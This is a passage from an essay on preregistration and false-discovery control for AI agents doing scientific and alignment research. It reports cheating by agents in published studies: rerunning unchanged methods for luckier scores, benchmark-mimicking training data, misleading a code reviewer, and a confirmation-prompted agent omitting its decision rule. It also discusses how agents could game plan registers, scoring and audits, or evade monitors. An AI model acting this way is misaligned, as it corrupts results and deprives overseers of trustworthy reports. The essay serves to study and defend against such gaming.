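An agent can also do the analysis properly and then misreport what it means. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the whole study 20 times, with the same data that 73 human teams had used to test the same hypothesis in an earlier project.

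Most of the agents' estimates, like most of the human ones, were not statistically significant. Giving the agents different prior opinions changed some of their methods but did not meaningfully change their estimates or verdicts. An explicit request to confirm the hypothesis substantially changed Claude Code's verdicts but did not change its estimates as much. The request had little effect on Codex.

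Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, reports that the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90% because Claude Code left out the decision rule. Such a rule might require at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant for the hypothesis to pass. Without it, readers had no threshold to check the estimates against, whereas they might have noticed if Claude Code had lowered the threshold to two of six. A reader who looked only at the tables of estimates would have found little wrong.

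Such requests did affect Codex in another test. *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026), a companion study, gave coding agents 221 tasks based on 54 social science papers to see whether they could reproduce published results. Vaughan reports that a prompt encouraging confirmation raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible results from 62% to 74% but cut its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. The prompt seems to have made Codex more likely to approve results whether or not they were reproducible. If half of all results were reproducible and Codex had to label each one reproducible or irreproducible, its approvals would have been right 86% of the time without the prompt and 65% with it.

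The immigration study also gives some idea of how well agents keep to a plan, because the agents began each run by writing one. Alizadeh and colleagues counted the statistical models that each plan implied. Claude Code planned about 20 on average and ran 53, and it exceeded its plan in every run. Codex's averages were close, at about 19 planned and 18 run, but three of its runs stopped after two models even though every plan implied at least 14. The human teams ran nearly twice as many models as they had planned.

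These counts are rough because they multiply the outcomes named in a plan by the measures of immigration, which makes harmless extra checks look like departures. Running fewer models than planned is more serious, since a reader can't tell what the missing ones would have shown. Nothing in the set-up required the agents to follow their plans, and they evidently didn't treat the plans as binding.

### 1,601 attempts to make models safer

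The systems that Luo and colleagues tested chose results by their test scores. A more recent alignment project also picks the best scores but holds back further tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten faults out of small open-weight models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

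Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and started again. The agents never saw the test questions.

Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper on its method, data and reasoning. The software froze this paper under a permanent identifier and later posted it unchanged with the score. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked that the code matched the paper and didn't use benchmark data. In effect, the agents preregistered their methods 1,601 times. They couldn't change their explanation of why a method should work after seeing its score, which rules out that form of HARKing, but they didn't have to predict how well it would work. Chen and colleagues also plot the score of every method, including the failures, so readers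 can see how many attempts it took to get each success.

They used three kinds of safety test.

| Test | What it decided | Could selection inflate the winner's score? |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five named benchmarks for each fault | Each method's place on the leaderboard | Yes, since the winner is the best of roughly 150 |
| A held-out benchmark the agents never heard about | Which of the leading methods went on to the final tests | Yes, but only slightly if there were few candidates |
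| Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation | Nothing | No |

If 150 methods were equally good and their scores independent, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high. The later tests are therefore much better evidence than the leaderboard. On the held-out benchmark, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten faults. If the training did nothing and each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of that would be about 1 in 1,000. Under Petri, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) similarly adds a holdout test after an agent finishes searching.

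The comparison with human researchers is less convincing. Twenty-eight people with experience of AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults that the humans worked on. But the humans, unlike the agents, couldn't see a score and try again. Chen and colleagues say that the agents' figure is biased upwards and that they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

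None of these tests can rule out a badly chosen measure. The study defines deception as making a false statement under pressure despite having information that it is false, which leaves out misleading omissions. Petri's open-ended conversations might reveal those omissions if its judge counted them.

### Lucky reruns

After each run, Chen and colleagues had a monitor search the agents' full logs, including their written reasoning, for cheating. Opus 4.8 then reviewed every suspicious case and confirmed 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). In 26 of the confirmed cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer that approved the code. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

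The lottery is the simplest form of p-hacking, and neither the software nor a user had prompted it. Only one of the 39 cases, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the 39 became the method the study reports for any fault.

Rerunning the same model once and taking the better score inflates the result by a little over half a standard error on average, compared with 2.6 standard errors for taking the best of 150 on the leaderboard. But readers know about the leaderboard and can allow for it, while they can't allow for a rerun that looks like a new method. A frozen paper wouldn't expose the rerun, because the method and the code would match it exactly. The agent's reasoning in the log shows why it submitted the same thing twice.

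The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor's final reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their idea of what is acceptable. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on high scores could tamper with the scoring or choose which runs to show. An agent that didn't write down its reasons would also be harder to catch.

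In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best brought the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. The score came from Petri, which had been the independent test in the main study but was used here to select the best set. The 65% is therefore the highest of more than 50 results, and needs a fresh test before anyone compares it with the 72%.

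## How preregistration could be imposed on automated researchers

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study couldn't skip freezing a paper before training. The evaluator scored only methods whose code a monitor had approved, and any edit to the code cancelled the approval. Human researchers can nearly always run an experiment first and write the plan afterwards. But an AI agent works inside software that its operator controls, so the operator can withhold the test data, the model or the computing time until the agent has filed a plan.

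Nobody seems to have built a complete system that does this, though most of the parts exist.

### From plan to audit

The agent would begin by filling in a form that software can read. Vaccaro's template covers most of what the form needs, including time limits and, for open models, any compression of the weights and a hash of the exact file. If each choice is a separate field, software could reject an incomplete plan and later check the entries against what happened, though these checks are only a proposal. The table shows part of such a plan, for testing one of many training methods an agent might try against deception.

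| Field | Entry | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Method 417 lowers deception in Model A | Lists every other plan by the same operator for this model and outcome |
| Model | Hashes of the trained and untrained files | The test uses files with the same hashes |
| Primary outcome | Share of conversations that Judge Model 2.1 marks deceptive | The test program loads only this judge |
| Test data | Block 417, with 480 held-out scenarios | No earlier plan has used the block |
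| Pilot history | 36 earlier runs, log attached | The log matches the operator's record of computing time |
| Decision rule | One-sided test, with a threshold set by the remaining error budget | The test program calculates the threshold |

It is easy to date the plan and store it where the agent can't edit it, and Chen and colleagues' software already does both. But filing a plan becomes compulsory only if the agent can't run the test without one. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a sandbox that could be used to block the test until a plan is filed. While the agent's code is developing a method, the held-out file doesn't exist on the part of the computer that the code can access. In tests, the code couldn't read the file even when it had the exact address.

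The sandbox isn't yet connected to the rest of Sargsyan's software. Lu's program for blocking unregistered studies has the same fault. The sandbox also can't hide public data. Sargsyan's main example uses wine measurements that come with a popular software library, so an agent could load them from there.

In Sargsyan's design, a separate program runs the test after the agent has finished developing its method. This program calculates the p-value from the held-out data, without using the agent's code for the statistics, and counts each test against an error budget. The programming language checks how the parts of a program fit together before running it, and a program that tested a hypothesis without updating the budget would fail that check.

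Every result, including the failures, then goes into a permanent record. This need not slow the research. Chen and colleagues posted all results to a forum that their five agents could read. When they removed the forum from a project on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% when they had it, although each figure comes from a single run.

Finally, an auditor compares the write-up with the plan and the logs. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a study of controlling models by altering their internal activity, automated part of this job. Its researchers registered a rule before each paid experiment, and their software links each rule to the experiment's verdict. The software raises an error if the paper omits a registered procedure or a weakness listed in the plan. It also checks each claim that a confidence interval excludes zero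 against the interval printed beside it. An outside auditor would need the logs and code too. Luo and colleagues' auditor did no better than chance without them.

An AI company could impose all of this on its own agents, but outsiders would need some power over the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to police an international ban on dangerous AI research. One is to make companies file their research plans with an authority, which could screen them automatically. The proposal is meant to stop forbidden work, not to make findings credible, but an authority that held the plans could also compare them with the resulting papers.

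### 475 false findings

Most of an automated researcher's positive findings can be false even if it follows every preregistration exactly. Suppose it registers and tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true, and reports every result. If the tests have 80% power, it will confirm 400 of the 500 true hypotheses. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 475 of the 9,500 false ones will also pass, so 54% of its positive findings will be false.

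The share of false findings is this high because only one hypothesis in 20 is true, compared with one in five in the earlier example. The number of hypotheses doesn't affect the share. A person who tested 100 hypotheses of the same quality would expect four true findings and nearly five false ones. But people who can run only a few experiments a year have to choose ideas they believe in. An agent that can run another test for ten dollars has little reason to be selective, so the average hypothesis probably becomes less likely to be true as the number of tests grows. Nobody is likely to replicate 875 findings to discover which ones are false.

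### Adjusting the threshold

The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of claimed findings that are false. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a simple way to do it. If a researcher tests m hypotheses with a threshold of t, chance alone will produce at most about mt passes. If k hypotheses pass in total, the false share is at most about mt/k. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the most generous threshold that keeps this share at or below a target q. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

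$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values.

With a 5% target and true effects all the same size, the threshold for the 10,000 hypotheses falls to about 0.0006. The agent then reports about 112 true findings and six false ones. This list is much more trustworthy but has lost nearly three quarters of the true findings.

Larger experiments can recover them. With about 530 conversations per copy instead of 240, power returns to 80%, and the list has about 400 true findings and 20 false ones. At two cents a conversation, all 10,000 tests would cost about $213,000 instead of $96,000, excluding training. An AI company could double every sample fairly easily, which psychologists can seldom do.

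Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure needs all the p-values before it accepts anything, whereas an agent often chooses its next hypothesis after seeing the last result. Online methods decide as each result arrives. In one family of them, called alpha-investing, the agent starts with a small budget of permitted error. Each test uses some of it up, and each discovery earns some back. Sargsyan's software uses a version called LORD, which sets the threshold for test number t at

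$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (q - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j<t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

W₀ is the starting budget, and the τ's are the positions of the earlier discoveries. The γ's are weights that add up to no more than 1 and shrink with time, so a recent discovery raises the threshold more than an old one.

Sargsyan illustrates this with five invented p-values for attempts to improve a program that classifies wines. The target is 5% and the starting budget is 0.005. The table adds the Benjamini-Hochberg limits for comparison.

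| Test | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | LORD limit | Accepted by both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.02 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.03 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.05 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.04 | 0.00093 | No |

An ordinary 5% threshold would also have accepted the second result. In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of the findings were false with that threshold and about 1% with LORD. The target was 5%, so LORD was stricter than it had to be and must have missed some true findings as a result.

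LORD also gives the agent a reason to test its best ideas first. With the same settings, an agent that had made no discoveries in its first 999 tests would need a p-value below about 0.0000002 on its 1,000th.

### Betting against a hypothesis

The guarantee for LORD assumes that the p-value of a false hypothesis doesn't depend on the other p-values, and the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee allows only some kinds of dependence. An agent's tests may overlap in complicated ways, and it may collect more data whenever a result looks promising. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) notes that e-values, a different measure of evidence, are often more natural than p-values when researchers collect data this way.

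An e-value works like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. The payout can't be negative. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected payout is at most $1, so the bettor can't expect a profit. The chance of ending up with $20 or more is then at most one in 20, because a higher chance would by itself push the expected payout above $1. In general, if the null hypothesis is true,

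$$P(E \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

A researcher who wants a 5% error rate therefore rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20.

One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is to take 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 then becomes an e-value of 5, short of the 20 needed to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. But the researcher can run a second experiment on new data and multiply the two e-values. If the second experiment also gives p = 0.01, the product is 25 and the null hypothesis is rejected. The researcher can stop at any point, or continue after a disappointing result, and the false positive rate stays at or below 5%. The drawback is that a single experiment would need a p-value of 0.000625 or lower, rather than the usual 0.05, to reject the null hypothesis by itself.

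*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called POPPER. One AI agent proposes a test of something that should follow if the hypothesis is false. It sees the names of the available tables and columns but none of the data, so it can't design the test around a pattern it has noticed. A checker rejects tests that have little to do with the hypothesis. Another agent writes the code for the test and reports a p-value. POPPER converts this to an e-value, multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests, and stops when the product is high enough or the attempts run out.

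In one example, POPPER examined whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to signal to one another. The first test found nothing (p = 1), which halved the stake to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. The third failed to produce a result. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and took the total to 30.78, well above the 10 needed for a 10% error rate. (That total is only right if the failed test also counted as 0.5.)

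Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on a collection of findings from six fields and on two sets of claims about genes. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. The target false positive rate was 10%.

| | Six fields | Genes and interleukin-2 | Genes and interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER: false positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER: power | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
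| Combining p-values by Fisher's method: false positives | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker: false positives | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, assumes independent tests and doesn't allow for stopping early, so its failure isn't surprising. The last row is more worrying, because it shows that the mathematical guarantee depends on which tests a language model classes as relevant. These results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER's false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 claims was 78%. False positives may also be harder to avoid on real data than on shuffled data, because real data contain correlations unrelated to the hypothesis.

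POPPER limits the error rate for one hypothesis at a time. Its power is roughly 60% and its error rate roughly 10%. If it tested 10,000 hypotheses and 5% were true, it would confirm about 300 true hypotheses and 950 false ones, so about 76% of its findings would be false. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work.

The e-BH procedure, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, accepts the hypotheses with the k largest e-values if the smallest of those values is at least m/(kq), where m is the number of hypotheses and q is the target false discovery rate. It works however the tests depend on one another. In the wine example, the two accepted results convert to e-values of 158 and 53, and both pass again because accepting two of five hypotheses requires e-values of at least 50. But on a list of 10,000 hypotheses, ZAP70's e-value of 30.78 would pass only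 if about 6,500 hypotheses had e-values at least as large. POPPER would need many more rounds of testing to support claims on that scale.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied e-BH to a problem closer to AI safety. Agents at Google DeepMind looked for patterns in other models' behavior, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents decided for themselves what they had discovered, the false discovery rate ranged from about 40% to 95%, depending on the method. Madras and colleagues then had the agents search with half the usual number of queries, used the other half to test the findings, and applied e-BH. This brought the rate close to the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries.

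Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, found more true patterns than ordinary e-BH with the same target error rate. Ordinary e-BH requires a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and guessing too high makes the standard of evidence stricter than necessary. DISCO uses the number the agent actually tested. To keep this from biasing the results, the usual version gives the part of the system that picks the next hypothesis only a rough grade of the evidence so far and withholds the model's answers. Because nobody has a complete list of a model's real habits, Madras and colleagues had to estimate all of these error rates, which they did by retesting each discovery with 100 new queries.

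### Getting round the register

An agent that can write a plan in seconds can register one for every possible outcome. Ten yes-or-no experiments have 1,024 possible sets of results. If an agent files a plan predicting each set, one plan will be right about all ten experiments. If the agent then cited only that plan, it would look like Maher's example of Peter and his coin flips.

Readers therefore need to see an operator's whole record whenever the operator cites one plan. If the plans are machine-readable, the register can attach the operator's other plans automatically, matching them by model and outcome rather than by wording. It can also score their predictions. Suppose an agent predicts with 90% confidence that a method will lower deception, and in another plan predicts with 90% confidence that it won't. A common score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result,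 counted as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. The two predictions average 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% both times.

The record and the error budget have to belong to the company rather than to each agent. Otherwise, 20 copies of an agent, each with its own 5% error budget, could all test the same useless method, and it would probably appear to work by chance in at least one test. A company could still get another budget by registering through a subsidiary, so the budget is safest with whoever holds the test data.

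Even a shared budget leaves a loophole, because the false discovery rate is an average over everything on the list. An agent could test 1,000 useless new methods alongside 1,000 obvious claims, such as that a model lies more when told to lie. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 5% target would accept all the obvious claims and about 26 of the useless methods. Only 2.5% of the findings would be false, but they would include every finding that a new method works. Separate budgets for new methods and routine checks would prevent this, provided the agent didn't decide which budget each test belonged to.

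Searching before filing is harder to stop. Inside a controlled system, the pilot history can come from the logs instead of the researcher's memory, which improves on Vaccaro's template. But the company can run another copy of the agent outside that system. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end AI chips. He thinks nobody could reliably find every group of chips that small. To prevent such a search, the study has to depend on something the company doesn't have, such as another organisation's scenarios or, as in the next-model protocol, a model that hasn't been released yet.

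Held-out scenarios would soon run out. Sargsyan gives each hypothesis its own share of the data, because an agent that sees the result of one test before proposing the next could gradually learn what is in a shared set. At 480 scenarios per test, 10,000 hypotheses would need 4.8 million scenarios. AILuminate's 12,000 confidential prompts would last for 25 tests. Sargsyan mentions that data could be reused if its keeper added random noise to each answer so that it revealed less, but the tests would then be less precise. A generator could write new scenarios for every test, but they would probably reflect its biases. Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern found with one way of generating prompts may not hold with others, and they leave the statistics of reused data as an open question.

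Dependence between tests can also produce many false findings at once. Suppose an agent compares 500 useless methods with the same 240 conversations from the untrained copy. That copy normally lies 30% of the time, but in about one sample in 20 it will lie in 35% or more of the conversations. If it lies in 35%, about a quarter of the methods will pass, producing about 125 false findings. The e-BH procedure would keep the average false discovery rate low over many such projects, but this project's list could still be mostly wrong. It would be better to use a fresh sample from the untrained copy for each test, or one very large sample for all of them.

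Software can check every paper against its plan, as RegCheck tries to do, but a person still has to judge whether an experiment made sense. Reviewers could pick papers at random after the agent has submitted all of them. If 50 out of 1,000 papers misreport their results, checking 50 random papers gives a 93% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones. Finding one should be enough to show that something is wrong with the system, though most of the bad papers would go unidentified.

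An automated auditor could read them all, but it may make the same mistakes as the researcher. If three auditors each miss 30% of errors independently, only about 3% of errors get past all of them. If all three are copies of one model and miss the same errors, 30% still get through. Using models from different companies would help, although those may share training data. None of these measures would be enough against an agent that tried to evade them.

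### Errors that no plan would expose

An honest agent that follows its plan perfectly can still mislead people. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider what would happen if AI agents did most of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. They argue that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, the result could be a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

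Bowkis and colleagues' main reason is that the research includes tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what to conclude about safety from a measurement. Researchers can't release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty. They then have to judge how relevant those substitutes are, and preregistering a test doesn't make it relevant. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to design their own measures eventually, and a hidden flaw in one of those would affect every later study that used it.

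Training may make such errors harder to see, because developers train agents on human approval and the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers don't notice. Some may also be unlike human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test of whether a model is hiding its aims and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested might see the name and behave well. An agent could register that file name, use it, and pass an audit that only compared the experiment with its plan.

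Errors can also arise when somebody combines studies that are individually sound, even if every study was registered and accurately reported. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each report evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability falls only to about 10%.

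In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't count on this, because the correction might come only after a company has released a dangerous model. They suggest an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would at least measure how much an auditor misses before anyone relies on the auditor.

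A registration form could also include a list of the agent's assumptions, so that software could warn readers when several papers depend on the same one. These warnings would cover only the assumptions that someone thought to list.
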